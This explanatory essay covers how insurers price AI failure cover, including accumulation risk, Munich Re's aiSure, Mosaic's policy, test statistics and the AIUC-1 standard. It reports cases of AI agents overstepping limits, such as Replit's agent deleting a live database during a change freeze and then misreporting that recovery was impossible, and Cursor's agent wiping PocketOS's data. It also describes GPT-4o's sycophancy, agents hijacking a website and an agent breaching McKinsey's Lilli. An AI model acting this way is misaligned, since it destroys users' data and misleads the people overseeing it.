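# How insurers fund, price and shape research on AI reliability

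## Insurance basics and the kinds of AI failure

AI reliability research studies how often AI systems give wrong or harmful results, and under what conditions. Some insurers now sell policies that pay when an AI system fails. Munich Re, AXA XL and the specialist firm Armilla AI all cover losses such as a model performing below expectations or producing false statements, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). To price that cover, an insurer needs to know how often such losses happen and how large they get, but it has few past claims to learn from. Research that measures failures can supply part of the missing information. Insurers therefore have reasons to encourage it, but their incentives may lead the field toward failures that can be counted and priced, and away from those that are rare, new or very large.

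### How insurance works

An insurance policy is a contract in which the policyholder pays a fixed sum, the premium, and the insurer promises to pay for certain losses if they occur. Insurers start from the expected loss when setting the premium, which is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. A company with a 1% chance each year of losing $100,000 has an expected loss of $1,000 a year. The insurer charges more than that to pay its staff and brokers and to provide a return to the investors whose money backs the promise. The company accepts the extra cost because it would rather lose a small, certain amount than risk losing a large one.

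Policies have a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay, and usually a deductible, which is the first part of any loss and is paid by the policyholder. An insurer that has sold a single policy with a $10 million limit loses the same amount whether the failure costs $10 million or $10 billion, so it has no more direct financial interest in preventing the larger failure than the smaller one.

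An insurer backs its policies with reserves, which pay the claims it expects, and capital, which covers claims beyond that in a bad year. It can also pass some of its risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, which lets it write larger policies than its own capital would support.

Insurers face two problems with information. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once somebody else will pay for the loss. Adverse selection occurs when an insurer cannot tell good risks from bad ones and charges them all the same, so careful firms find the price too high and stay away while careless ones sign up. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) see both problems in AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies. The report draws on a survey of 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance. Businesses that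 had suffered severe generative AI failures showed more demand for cover. Jia and colleagues take this as a sign of possible adverse selection, but it is a weak sign because a firm that has had a bad failure may also have fixed the cause.

Insurers still face a real information gap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two AI voice agents that handle financial advice. They look alike from the outside, but one has filters on its output and a person checking its work, and the other has neither. An insurer that cannot see the difference will overcharge the firm with these safeguards and undercharge the firm without them. Trout and colleagues have an interest in the growth of this market, since the lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and several others work for insurers or brokers. The group also includes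 academics and staff of AI developers.

Policies also differ in whose loss they cover. First-party cover pays for damage to the policyholder's own systems, data or business. Liability cover pays when the policyholder harms someone else who then makes a legal claim, and it typically includes the cost of defending the case. A shop whose AI agent corrupts its stock records has a first-party loss. If the agent gives a customer dangerous advice and the customer sues, the shop faces a liability claim.

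Some harms fall under neither heading. Trout and colleagues remark that public databases of AI incidents often record diffuse harms to society, which do not interest insurers because nobody can sue over them. This is a small but direct piece of evidence about insurers' incentives, since a harm can be serious and well documented without affecting any claim they will pay.

### One cause, many claims

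Insurance works best when losses are independent, meaning that one policyholder's loss doesn't make another's more likely. Losses from AI failures are less likely to be independent because many companies build on the same few models.

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 loss. The expected total loss is $1 million a year whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year. If they share a single cause, such as a flaw in a model that all 1,000 companies use, either every policyholder has a loss or none does, so the insurer can expect no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in claims in the remaining year.

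The two cases differ in their standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically stray from the average. It is $100,000 × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about $0.3 million, for independent failures, and $100 million × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about $10 million, for the shared cause. Selling ten times as many policies would raise the standard deviation about threefold if failures are independent, which reduces the risk per policy, but tenfold if they share a cause, which leaves the risk per policy unchanged.

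European Union law requires insurers to hold enough capital to cover unexpected losses over one year at a confidence level of 99.5%, as set out in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* from EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority. Applied to these 1,000 policies alone, the rule gives the following results.

| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $1 million | $1 million |
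| Standard deviation | about $0.3 million | about $10 million |
| Loss at the 99.5% level | $1.9 million | $100 million |
| Capital needed beyond the expected loss | $0.9 million | $99 million |

If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting their capital at risk, the charge comes to $72 per policy in the first version and $7,920 in the second, for a policy with an expected loss of $1,000. Few customers would pay the second charge. The rule can also miss large losses. If the shared flaw had a 0.4% chance of appearing instead of 1%, it would fall outside the 99.5% level, and the rule applied to this book alone would require no capital for it, although the loss would still be $100 million.

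Insurers call this problem accumulation risk. Reinsurance helps when the reinsurer's other business is unrelated, such as hurricane insurance in Florida, but helps much less if the reinsurer has taken on the same AI risk from twenty other insurers. Actual portfolios lie between the two versions. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which most AI products are built. They add that each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most application developers keep a rival provider's model ready as a backup. Nobody yet has the claims history to measure how much these practices reduce the correlation.

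### Four kinds of failure

Trout and colleagues divide the common failures of AI agents into four kinds: reliability failures, alignment failures, security failures and failures that arise when agents interact. An AI agent here is a system that takes instructions in ordinary language, makes a plan and acts on it with little or no supervision. The categories overlap, but they help identify which losses an insurer could price.

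A reliability failure occurs when an AI system performs inconsistently or wrongly on a task it is supposed to handle. The standard example is Air Canada's chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, used the airline's website to look for a reduced bereavement fare. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the same site ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

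Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal member found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The member rejected what he took to be the airline's argument, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48. The tribunal awarded the difference of C$650.88, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

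Trout and colleagues describe the Air Canada chatbot's wrong answer as a hallucination, the usual word for a false statement that a language model makes confidently. That goes slightly beyond the record, since Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. Whether the error was a hallucination hardly matters to an insurer, because each wrong answer has a modest cost, customers ask similar questions every day, and a tester can put the same questions to the chatbot and count the errors.

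Security failures are harder to count because they depend on an adversary. Trout and colleagues cite Lilli, an internal AI platform at the consulting firm McKinsey with more than 40,000 users. An autonomous agent exploited a flaw in Lilli and within two hours could read and change its database, including the standing instructions that governed the AI's behaviour. A test can reveal such a flaw, but the loss depends on who finds it and what they want. Insurance can also affect the number of attackers. Some scholars argue that insuring ransom payments has made ransomware more profitable.

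The fourth kind of failure occurs when agents influence one another in ways their developers did not plan. Seetharaman and Satter (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Hijacked German Website in Previously Undisclosed AI Breakout*, reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Testing one agent at a time might not reveal this behaviour, and insurers have little basis for estimating how often it will occur or what it will cost.

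### Alignment failures that have a price

An alignment failure occurs when an AI system pursues an aim that its developer or user did not intend. Many actual cases are much more ordinary than the one the term often brings to mind, an advanced system secretly working against its makers. No insurer could price that scenario from experience.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It then produced a false message that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin later got the data back.

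Accounts differ on whether the agent tried to hide the deletion. Trout and colleagues write that it faked about 4,000 records to cover it up. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) lists a database of 4,000 fictional people among the agent's other errors and does not connect it with the deletion. The agent's own explanation, that it had "panicked", is more text from the same model and poor evidence of why it acted. Whether the case counts as an alignment failure depends on the definition. It plainly qualifies under Trout and colleagues' broad definition, which includes misunderstandings as well as adversarial behaviour.

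The cost was modest. Replit's chief executive promised Lemkin a refund, according to Gizmodo, and Lemkin had earlier mentioned extra charges of $607.70 for three and a half days' use. His only other loss was time. Replit also changed its product so that the agent would do development work on a separate database from the live one. An underwriter (the person who decides whether to insure a risk, and at what price) can ask about this sort of precaution on a form.

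In a similar case in April 2026, a coding agent from Cursor deleted the entire live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software mainly for car rental firms, in about nine seconds. Leib (2026) reported the incident in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The disruption lasted 30 hours, and the company has since recovered the data. Insurers know how to value this kind of disruption, and lost business is commonly the largest part of a claim under a cyber policy, according to Claims Journal. However, such policies are usually written for a break-in or some other security event, and an agent's misuse of access its owner gave it may not qualify.

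The security company Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells products meant to prevent such damage. The count suggests that the Replit deletion was not a one-off, but without the number of agents in use, insurers can't calculate a failure rate from it. If they knew, for example, that one coding agent in 2,000 wiped a live database each year, at an average cost of $40,000, they could calculate an expected loss of $20 per agent.

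Insurers can therefore price some alignment failures. They can price the deletions because these hit one company at a time and a backup limits the damage. If either condition were missing, the price would be much harder to set. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later after many users found it so sycophantic that it reinforced some people's delusions. The model's behavior also departed from what its developer wanted, but it affected everyone who relied on the updated model at once.

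### Three channels from insurers to research

Insurers could shape research by paying for it, setting prices that reward its results, and making tests a condition of cover, all of which Trout and colleagues recommend.

Insurers influence research most directly by paying for it. An insurer has reason to fund a study that will reduce its claims or improve its pricing, but competitors also benefit once the results are public, so each company is tempted to let the others pay. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers still have a strong motive to fund work on correlated failures, because lower accumulation risk would let them sell more policies. The worked example partly supports this argument. In it, a shared cause ties up $99 million of capital, so research that reliably broke the link between policies would be very valuable. But an insurer that has excluded such losses has no capital tied up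 in them, and Trout and colleagues also report that insurers currently manage accumulation through exclusions and low limits.

Insurance prices can encourage reliability research by influencing which models policyholders choose. If a better-tested model has a 0.5% chance of causing the $100,000 loss instead of 1%, the expected loss falls by $500, and the insurer can offer a discount of about that size. This gives the customer a reason to choose the better model and its developer a reason to do the research. The discount depends on a measured failure rate, which testers estimate by running the system on a sample of realistic tasks. It also depends on the customer being able to reduce the risk. A company can switch models or keep a backup, but it cannot repair a flaw inside a model that a thousand other companies also use.

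An insurer can set conditions of cover, refusing to sell a policy or pay a claim unless the policyholder has carried out certain tests. Jia and colleagues suggest compulsory model audits, third-party certification and reporting duties, partly as a remedy for moral hazard. Such conditions put pressure on a customer only to the extent that it needs insurance. A firm with too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause has less to lose by going uninsured, so the pressure on it is weak.

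Some tests also suit a contractual condition better than others, because both sides must be able to agree on whether the policyholder has met it. A performance evaluation, which measures how often a system fails in expected use, can produce a score to compare with an agreed threshold. Red teaming, a deliberate attempt to make a system fail, is harder to use as a pass mark, because testers who find no failures may have tested a robust system or may have run out of time or ideas.

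## Contracts that pay when a model misses a measured target

Munich Re, a large German reinsurer that also owns ordinary insurance companies, has sold a policy called aiSure since 2018. It pays when a model's measured results fall below a level that both sides agreed in advance. Few customers bought it at first, according to *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022), and Munich Re formed a dedicated AI insurance team only in 2021, after business had picked up. Most public information about aiSure comes from Munich Re's marketing and interviews with its staff, which are good sources on how the contracts work but weaker evidence of their effectiveness.

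### Who buys the cover

Many buyers of these contracts sell AI themselves. A start-up with a fraud-detection model may have good test results, but a bank has little reason to trust an unknown company. The start-up can offer a performance guarantee, promising to compensate the bank if the model misses too much fraud. That promise is worth little if the start-up couldn't afford to pay, so Munich Re takes on the cost. In the podcast episode *Insuring Non-Determinism* (Deighan and Diesinger, 2025), Munich Re underwriter Peter Bärnreuther said that his team gets more business from vendors than from companies that use AI, and that IT security supplies the most cases, followed by renewable energy.

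A company can also insure a model that it uses itself. Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* gives the example of a bank that replaces its property valuers with its own model. Munich Re reviews the model, then covers the bank's losses if the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. That standard would be awkward to apply because somebody has to decide what a human valuer would have said, a judgment that a numerical threshold avoids.

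The main attraction for vendors is faster sales. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggests that a guarantee can replace the trial period in which a customer tests a product before buying it: "why perform lengthy POCs [proofs of concept] when the outcome is insured?" If customers take this advice, they will test less and rely more on the insurer's assessment.

### From metric to payout

The vendor and the insurer must first choose a metric they can later check against real outcomes. For example, they can compare a valuation model's estimates with sale prices. The choice of metric also affects how the vendor behaves. A fraud detector that flags every transaction catches all fraud but is useless, so a guarantee should limit false alarms as well as missed cases. Bärnreuther described a start-up that guaranteed customers its software would find every fault in their solar panels and raise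 no false alarms.

Munich Re then assesses the model. The applicant fills in a form about its use case, model and how it measures performance, and Munich Re's data scientists question the people who built the model. *Insuring AI*, a set of slides by Prosiegel, another Munich Re underwriter, divides the assessment into two parts. One covers the vendor's process, including its data, its training methods and how it monitors and updates the model. The other covers records of the model's performance in stress tests, over time and across subsets of cases. The subsets matter because a good average can hide a group of cases on which the model does badly.

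In Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re’s Michael Berger* (2024), Berger, who then led Munich Re's AI insurance team, described two kinds of trigger. The policy can pay for each error, starting with the first, or once the error rate crosses an agreed threshold.

A policy that pays only for errors above a set rate costs less than one that pays for every error. Suppose a model makes 100,000 decisions a year, gets 2% of them wrong, and each error costs $50. A policy that pays for every error has expected claims of $100,000 a year, so most of the premium is money the customer will get back later. A policy that pays only for errors above 3% pays nothing in a normal year. If the rate reaches 4%, it pays for the extra 1,000 errors, or $50,000.

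The payout may be the customer's actual loss or a sum set by formula. Bärnreuther gave the example of a start-up that estimates the health of electric-car batteries from data alone. If its estimate is off by more than 2%, the customer receives eight times what it paid for that battery's assessment, without anyone having to calculate the actual loss.

The people who use the model do most of the monitoring. In the solar case, the panel owner reports an error and supplies proof, the start-up pays the owner, and Munich Re reimburses the start-up.

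Contracts differ on whether the cause of a miss matters. Berger said that an aiSure trigger applies whatever the cause. The cover for MKIII, a start-up whose model screens borrowers for credit unions, seems narrower. Lucas reports in *AI makes mistakes?* that it pays when borrowers default more often than the model predicts because the model made mistakes, but not because of interest rates, economic shocks or new regulation. But Munich Re's *aiSure* page lists "shifts in borrower behavior" among the causes it covers for MKIII. A rise in interest rates changes how borrowers behave, so the two descriptions are hard to reconcile without the policy wording. The difference would matter most in a recession, when many borrowers default at once.

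### The Mosaic policy

In February 2026, Mosaic, a specialist insurer based in Bermuda, began selling a version of this cover to AI vendors, with Munich Re providing technical expertise and reinsurance. The limit is €15 million, US$15 million or C$15 million, according to *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026).

The policy states an accuracy target, which differs for each customer, and pays if the model misses it. Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, gave examples in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. A vendor might guarantee that its property valuations will fall within 10% of the final sale price, or that its software will catch 95% of manufacturing defects or 98% of fraudulent transactions. The policy can pay without a cyberattack or outage, so it fills part of the gap in cyber policies,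 but only for errors that the guarantee describes. If a coding agent deleted a customer's database, as Replit's did, the policy would not pay unless the vendor had guaranteed something about deletions.

Mixides calls the structure "parametric-like". A parametric policy pays a preset amount when a specified event occurs, regardless of the actual loss. Mosaic's trigger resembles that, but Bertram says the policy covers what the vendor owes its customer under the guarantee, so the payout still depends on the contract between them.

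Mosaic also requires historical data comparing the model's predictions with real outcomes, to judge whether the promised accuracy is realistic. An established fraud model can easily meet this condition, but a new kind of system has no such history, however carefully its developer built it.

### What a test of 2,000 cases can support

Suppose a vendor tests its model on 2,000 cases and finds 40 errors, for an estimated failure rate of 2%. A different 2,000 cases would probably have given a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much such estimates typically vary. Here it is √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 2,000), or about 0.31 percentage points.

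To get an approximate one-sided 95% upper bound, the insurer adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimate:

2% + 1.645 × 0.31% ≈ 2.5%

If the insurer does this for many models, the bound will be at or above the true failure rate about 95% of the time. (The formula is a little optimistic, and an exact calculation gives 2.6%.)

The insurer has good reason to base its price on 2.5% rather than 2%. With 100,000 decisions a year at $50 per error, a policy that pays for every error would cost $100,000 a year at a 2% error rate and $125,000 at 2.5%. An insurer that charges for the lower rate when the higher one is true loses $25,000 a year before staff costs. Some models will also do well on a test by luck, and these will look like the best risks and get the cheapest cover. The models that an insurer accepts will therefore tend to perform worse in use than in the test, and the 2.5% bound leaves some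 room for that.

Munich Re has not said it uses this bound, but its research follows similar reasoning. The company says it can price performance risk automatically, and refers readers to two papers that its staff wrote with university researchers. Neither paper gives a formula for the premium. *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023) deals with models that predict a number, such as a battery's remaining health. The paper requires an estimate of the failure rate to be accurate and no lower than the true rate.

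Their method starts with a tolerance, say 10 units either side of the prediction, and a set of cases the model did not train on. In the simplest version, the estimated failure rate is roughly the share of those cases in which the model missed by more than the tolerance. Singh and colleagues prove that, for one common form of the method, the estimate is on average at least as high as the true rate. This guarantee is weaker than a 95% bound, because any single estimate can still be too low.

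The other paper, *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024), covers models that sort things into categories. These models usually attach a probability to each answer. Ghandwani and colleagues warn that the probability for the model's top answer is often too high, so an insurer who used it in place of a test could underestimate the risk. They compare several ways to correct the probabilities, including their own version of Singh and colleagues' method. That version gave cautious estimates in experiments, but they could not prove that it always would.

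A vendor can lower the upper bound on its model's error rate by testing more cases. With 400 errors in 20,000 cases, the estimate is still 2%, but the upper bound falls from 2.5% to about 2.2%, and the corresponding annual loss falls from $125,000 to about $108,000. The larger test could therefore save the vendor up to $17,000 a year in premium, although it only measures the model's reliability more precisely and doesn't improve it.

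### When the world changes after the test

The upper bound allows for bad luck in the choice of test cases, but the failure rate can still rise far above it if the cases themselves change.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs a model receives, while the right answer for any given input stays the same. Suppose 1,800 of the 2,000 test cases were easy and produced 18 errors, a rate of 1%, while the other 200 were hard and produced 22 errors, a rate of 11%. The overall rate is 2%, as before. If hard cases then rise from 10% to 40% of the total, the overall rate becomes 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 11%, or 5%, which is twice the upper bound even though the model hasn't changed.

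An insurer that knows the new mix can correct for it by giving the hard cases more weight, as in this calculation. The corrected estimate is less certain because the 11% figure comes from only 200 cases. Its upper bound is about 6.5%, so the margin for error has grown from half a percentage point to one and a half. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated data. Under a strong shift, the unweighted methods underestimated the risk on average. The weighted methods did not, but their estimates varied widely. The simulation supplied the correct weights, which an insurer would have to estimate.

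Concept drift is a change in the right answer for a given input. Bärnreuther described a fraud model that had learned to treat short-term hotel bookings as a sign of fraud. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, many honest customers began making such bookings. The model flagged more honest customers and missed more fraud, its developers could not retrain it fast enough, and Munich Re had several small losses. Reweighting the old cases would not have helped because the link they showed between short-term bookings and fraud no longer held, so the developers needed new cases with up-to-date answers.

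Drift can also be expensive. Munich Re's *Mind the Gap* (2024) describes how Zillow, an American property company, relied on models to forecast the prices of homes it bought and resold. The forecasts were inaccurate, and in 2021 Zillow closed its home-buying business, cutting 2,000 jobs. Bärnreuther, apparently describing the same case, put the company's loss at more than $300 million, about twenty times the Mosaic limit.

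Munich Re writes its policies for one year, which limits how much conditions can change before it sets a new price. Before offering cover, it checks how quickly the client's team could retrain and release a model. These precautions offer little protection against accumulation risk, such as a new attack method that defeats every fraud model or an update that worsens a widely used foundation model. Bärnreuther said an insurer can do little about this risk except limit its total exposure and seek clients that use different foundation models.

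Munich Re's known claims fit this account. Berger described one in which a fraud model, by chance, received more difficult cases than its training data had contained. Chance is a good explanation when the number of cases is small. A model with a true failure rate of 2% has about a 5% chance of exceeding 2.5% over 2,000 decisions, but almost no chance over 100,000. Berger's other example, which may be the hotel-booking case, involved a change in the data that took the client a couple of months to correct. He said that Munich Re had not really seen a loss caused by a mistake by a client's data scientists.

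Bertram told The Royal Gazette that the product already had claims experience, but he didn't give the number of policies, the number of claims or the share of premiums paid out in claims. Berger, Bärnreuther and Munich Re's product pages don't give these figures either. Although the product has been sold for eight years, an outsider cannot check from these sources whether its prices match the losses.

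### Hallucinations and copyright

Generative models are harder to score because a request for a summary or a picture has no single correct answer. Munich Re's February 2024 white paper, *Insuring Generative AI*, addresses this by narrowing what is tested so that failures can be counted. The developer picks one task, restricts the topics and format of the inputs, and defines precisely what counts as a hallucination. The parties then test the model on a representative sample of inputs. Each output passes or fails, so the arithmetic is the same as for 40 errors in 2,000 cases.

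An airline could do this for a chatbot that answers only questions about fares by checking each answer against its published rules. But under the white paper's design, the cover pays only if damage occurs and the model has missed its threshold. If the chatbot gave wrong answers at the expected rate, the cover would not pay for a single customer's claim like Jake Moffatt's.

The foundation model a product is built on can also change without warning. Munich Re says that if the underlying model gets worse, it can pause the cover, adjust the threshold or change the fee. All three protect the insurer from a fault that many of its clients share, but a pause does so by leaving the customer uninsured just when the model has become less reliable.

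For copyright, the white paper proposes measuring the similarity between the model's output and protected works. The insurer and the customer agree on a measure and a threshold, run a representative sample of prompts, and count the outputs that exceed the threshold. If 5 images in 10,000 do, the rate is 0.05%, and a business that publishes 20,000 images a year should expect about ten that are too similar to a protected work.

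The insurer should expect fewer lawsuits than failed images, because a copyright owner has to notice an image and decide to sue. A court will then apply a legal test instead of the insurer's similarity score. The cost per case is also uncertain, since statutory damages in the United States can reach $150,000 for a single wilful infringement. The score therefore measures how often the model fails, but leaves most of the legal risk unmeasured.

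The white paper also describes training methods that limit how far a model's outputs depend on any one protected work. These methods allow the insurer to calculate a probability of infringement more directly. In 2024 Munich Re said it hoped to offer full liability cover once the law was clearer. It now sells a policy that covers lawsuits, including the legal costs, over images "substantially similar" to protected ones. Bärnreuther said in 2025 that data on infringement could still be hard to obtain.

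### Why rare disasters are harder to insure

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If a system fails with probability p on each use, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

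To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million in total.

The same bound allows a much larger expected loss for disasters than for errors that cost little. The table shows the highest expected loss per use consistent with the test result, calculated by multiplying the bound by each of two possible losses.

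| Trials with no failure | Upper bound on failure rate | If a failure costs $50 | If a failure costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | $0.50 | $1 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $0.05 | $100,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | $0.00005 | $100 |

An afternoon of testing may be enough to price coverage for a $50 error. For a $100 million disaster, three million trials without a failure would still be consistent with an expected loss of $100 per use, and few products could support a premium based on that figure.

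Munich Re similarly says on the page for its aiSure product that AI insurance suits "high frequency, low severity events", in contrast to traditional policies against catastrophic loss. It adds that these events can build up into a large total loss or a class action, so "low severity" describes each error and not necessarily the final bill.

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A tester learns much less from a million slight variations on one question than from a million different questions, and learns little from ordinary inputs about what a determined attacker could do.

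Insurers can use evidence other than repeated trials. They cover earthquakes, for example, by using geological records and engineering models of how buildings respond. Something comparable might work for an AI system with two safeguards, if a disaster requires both to fail. About 3,000 trials of each safeguard without a failure would bound its failure rate at one in a thousand, and the rate at which both fail together at roughly one in a million, provided that they fail independently. If the same input can defeat both, the calculation is invalid, and finding out whether such an input exists takes a different kind of research from measuring an error rate.

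## Tests and audits used to insure AI agents

A performance guarantee depends on one figure that both sides can check, such as the share of fraudulent payments a model catches, but no single figure can summarize the risks of an AI agent that handles refunds for a bank. The agent might misstate the refund rules, reveal one customer's details to another, or send money to a fraudster who persuades it to. Each failure has its own rate and cost, and a new tool or a change to the agent's instructions can suddenly alter several of these rates and costs. To set a premium, an insurer has to combine several kinds of test with considerable judgment.

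### A formula for the premium

Trout and colleagues propose a schematic formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system features × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of an incident, probability is the chance of one per use, and exposure is the number of uses. Their product is the expected loss. The next three terms adjust that loss for the agent's safeguards, the industry it works in, and accumulation risk. The table applies the formula to the bank's refund agent, using invented values.

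| Term | Invented value | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | $40 per incident | Past incidents, red teaming |
| Probability | 0.1% per conversation | Performance evaluation |
| Exposure | 500,000 conversations a year | Usage data |
| System features | 0.8 | Review of safeguards |
| Sector | 1.5 | Judgment |
| Accumulation loading | 1.25 | Judgment |
| Profit margin | 20% | Insurer's choice |

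The expected loss is $40 × 0.1% × 500,000, or $20,000 a year. The three multipliers raise it to $30,000, and dividing by 0.8 gives a premium of $37,500. The formula has no separate term for staff and broker costs, so the 20% margin has to cover those as well.

The probability comes mainly from a performance evaluation. Suppose testers run 10,000 realistic conversations and find 100 wrong answers, a rate of 1%. The insurer pays only when a wrong answer leads to a claim, and many customers won't notice the mistake or won't complain. The 0.1% in the table assumes one wrong answer in ten leads to a claim. If the true figure is one in five, the premium should be $75,000. Testing the agent more thoroughly would not show which figure is right, because that depends on what customers do.

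Trout and colleagues think tests have two advantages over claims records. A test measures a particular agent, which matters because two agents that use the same model can fail at very different rates. It also measures the current version of the agent, whereas claims records describe older ones.

They use red teaming to inform severity, because it shows how badly an agent can fail. But a red team looks for the worst case rather than the average loss that the formula requires. Suppose the team persuades the refund agent to pay out $5,000 that nobody is owed. Using $5,000 instead of $40 in the formula would raise the expected loss to $2.5 million, which is far too high because most mistakes cost much less.

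The insurer should price successful attacks separately, which requires knowing how often they will happen. One successful attack in every million conversations would add $2,500 to the expected loss and bring the premium to about $42,000. One in every 100,000, or five a year, would add $25,000 and bring the premium to about $84,000. The red team has shown that the attack works, but not how many people will try it, so its finding is more useful as a reason to add a safeguard than as a basis for the premium. If the bank caps refunds at $200, five attacks a year would cost $1,000 instead of $25,000, unless the attackers respond by making more of them.

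Insurers usually estimate exposure from a company's size or revenue. These are poor guides, since one firm may occasionally use an agent to summarise documents while another of the same size runs hundreds that deal with customers. Trout and colleagues suggest getting usage data from the model's provider, much as some car insurers collect driving data from a device in the vehicle. The provider could also tell the insurer whether a customer has switched off content filters, or whether an agent sold for customer support has started giving financial advice.

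The multiplier for system features rewards safeguards. Cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and Trout and colleagues want similar price differences for AI. They would give more credit to a defence that blocks an attack by design than to a filter that a creative attacker can get around. But if the testers ran the agent with its safeguards on, the measured failure rate already reflects them, and a further discount would count them twice.

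The accumulation loading is the least certain term, as Trout and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier example of 1,000 policies, the capital charge was $72 on an expected loss of $1,000 when failures were independent, a loading of about 1.07. With one shared cause, the charge was $7,920, a loading of about 8.9. Those loadings would put the refund agent's premium at about $32,000 and $268,000, respectively. Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk is currently low or manageable through exclusions, but no test of a single agent can confirm that. "Chaos testing", in which testers corrupt one agent's output to see whether the fault spreads, helps only with failures inside one policyholder's system.

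### What AIUC-1 requires

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) publishes a standard, AIUC-1, meant to supply much of this evidence. The company announced itself in July 2025 with $15 million from investors (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). It has since raised $40 million (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, which cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Companies meet them through 130 controls, half of them mandatory, and the set that applies depends on what the agent does. These figures come from Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide from ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate. Limebear says the whole process takes four to eight weeks. A company first finds and fixes gaps in its safeguards and policies,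 then AIUC attacks the live system, and an auditor reviews the evidence.

AIUC accredits the auditors, which include Schellman and the British standards body BSI. The company runs the recurring technical tests itself and issues the certificate, according to its *Response to Consultation* (2026), which it submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

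For example, the standard requires a company to guard against hallucinations, or false answers, with measures such as citations or a warning when the agent is unsure. The company must also have an outside expert test for hallucinations at least every three months. This testing is mandatory for agents that produce text or speech, according to a copy of the requirement on myctrl.tools, *Third-party testing for hallucinations*. The tester's report must describe the method and findings, and track the company's progress in fixing problems.

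The published requirements set no maximum hallucination rate and no numerical pass mark for any other test. AIUC may apply its own limits, but a buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell whether the agent gives a false answer once in 100 conversations or once in 10,000. For the refund agent, that difference would change the premium a hundredfold. An insurer therefore needs the test results, and AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, has said a score from the tests is used in designing policies, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).

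ISO 42001, an international standard, deals with hallucination less directly. An accredited body certifies that a company has a sound system for managing AI, including policies, documents and leadership reviews, but does not test how a particular agent behaves. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, is voluntary guidance and offers no certificate. Neither requires an outsider to count an agent's false answers. The security executive Lenny Zeltser draws the same contrast in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, and advises buyers to look for ISO 42001 as well, since AIUC-1 focuses less on the organisation that runs the agent.

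An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, with technical retests every quarter. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* notes that AIUC has not published a procedure for an agent that fails a retest. Mindgard sells testing software for AI systems and recommends it in the same article, but the missing procedure matters to insurers, which need to know whether cover continues while a company fixes a fault.

AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. The January 2026 revision added controls for voice agents. The 15 July 2026 release includes two requirements that directly affect coding agents. One requires companies to keep passwords and access keys out of the code an agent generates. The other concerns flaws in that code. For example, a company can check that a software package exists before its agent recommends it, so that attackers can't exploit a name the agent invented by publishing malicious software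 under it.

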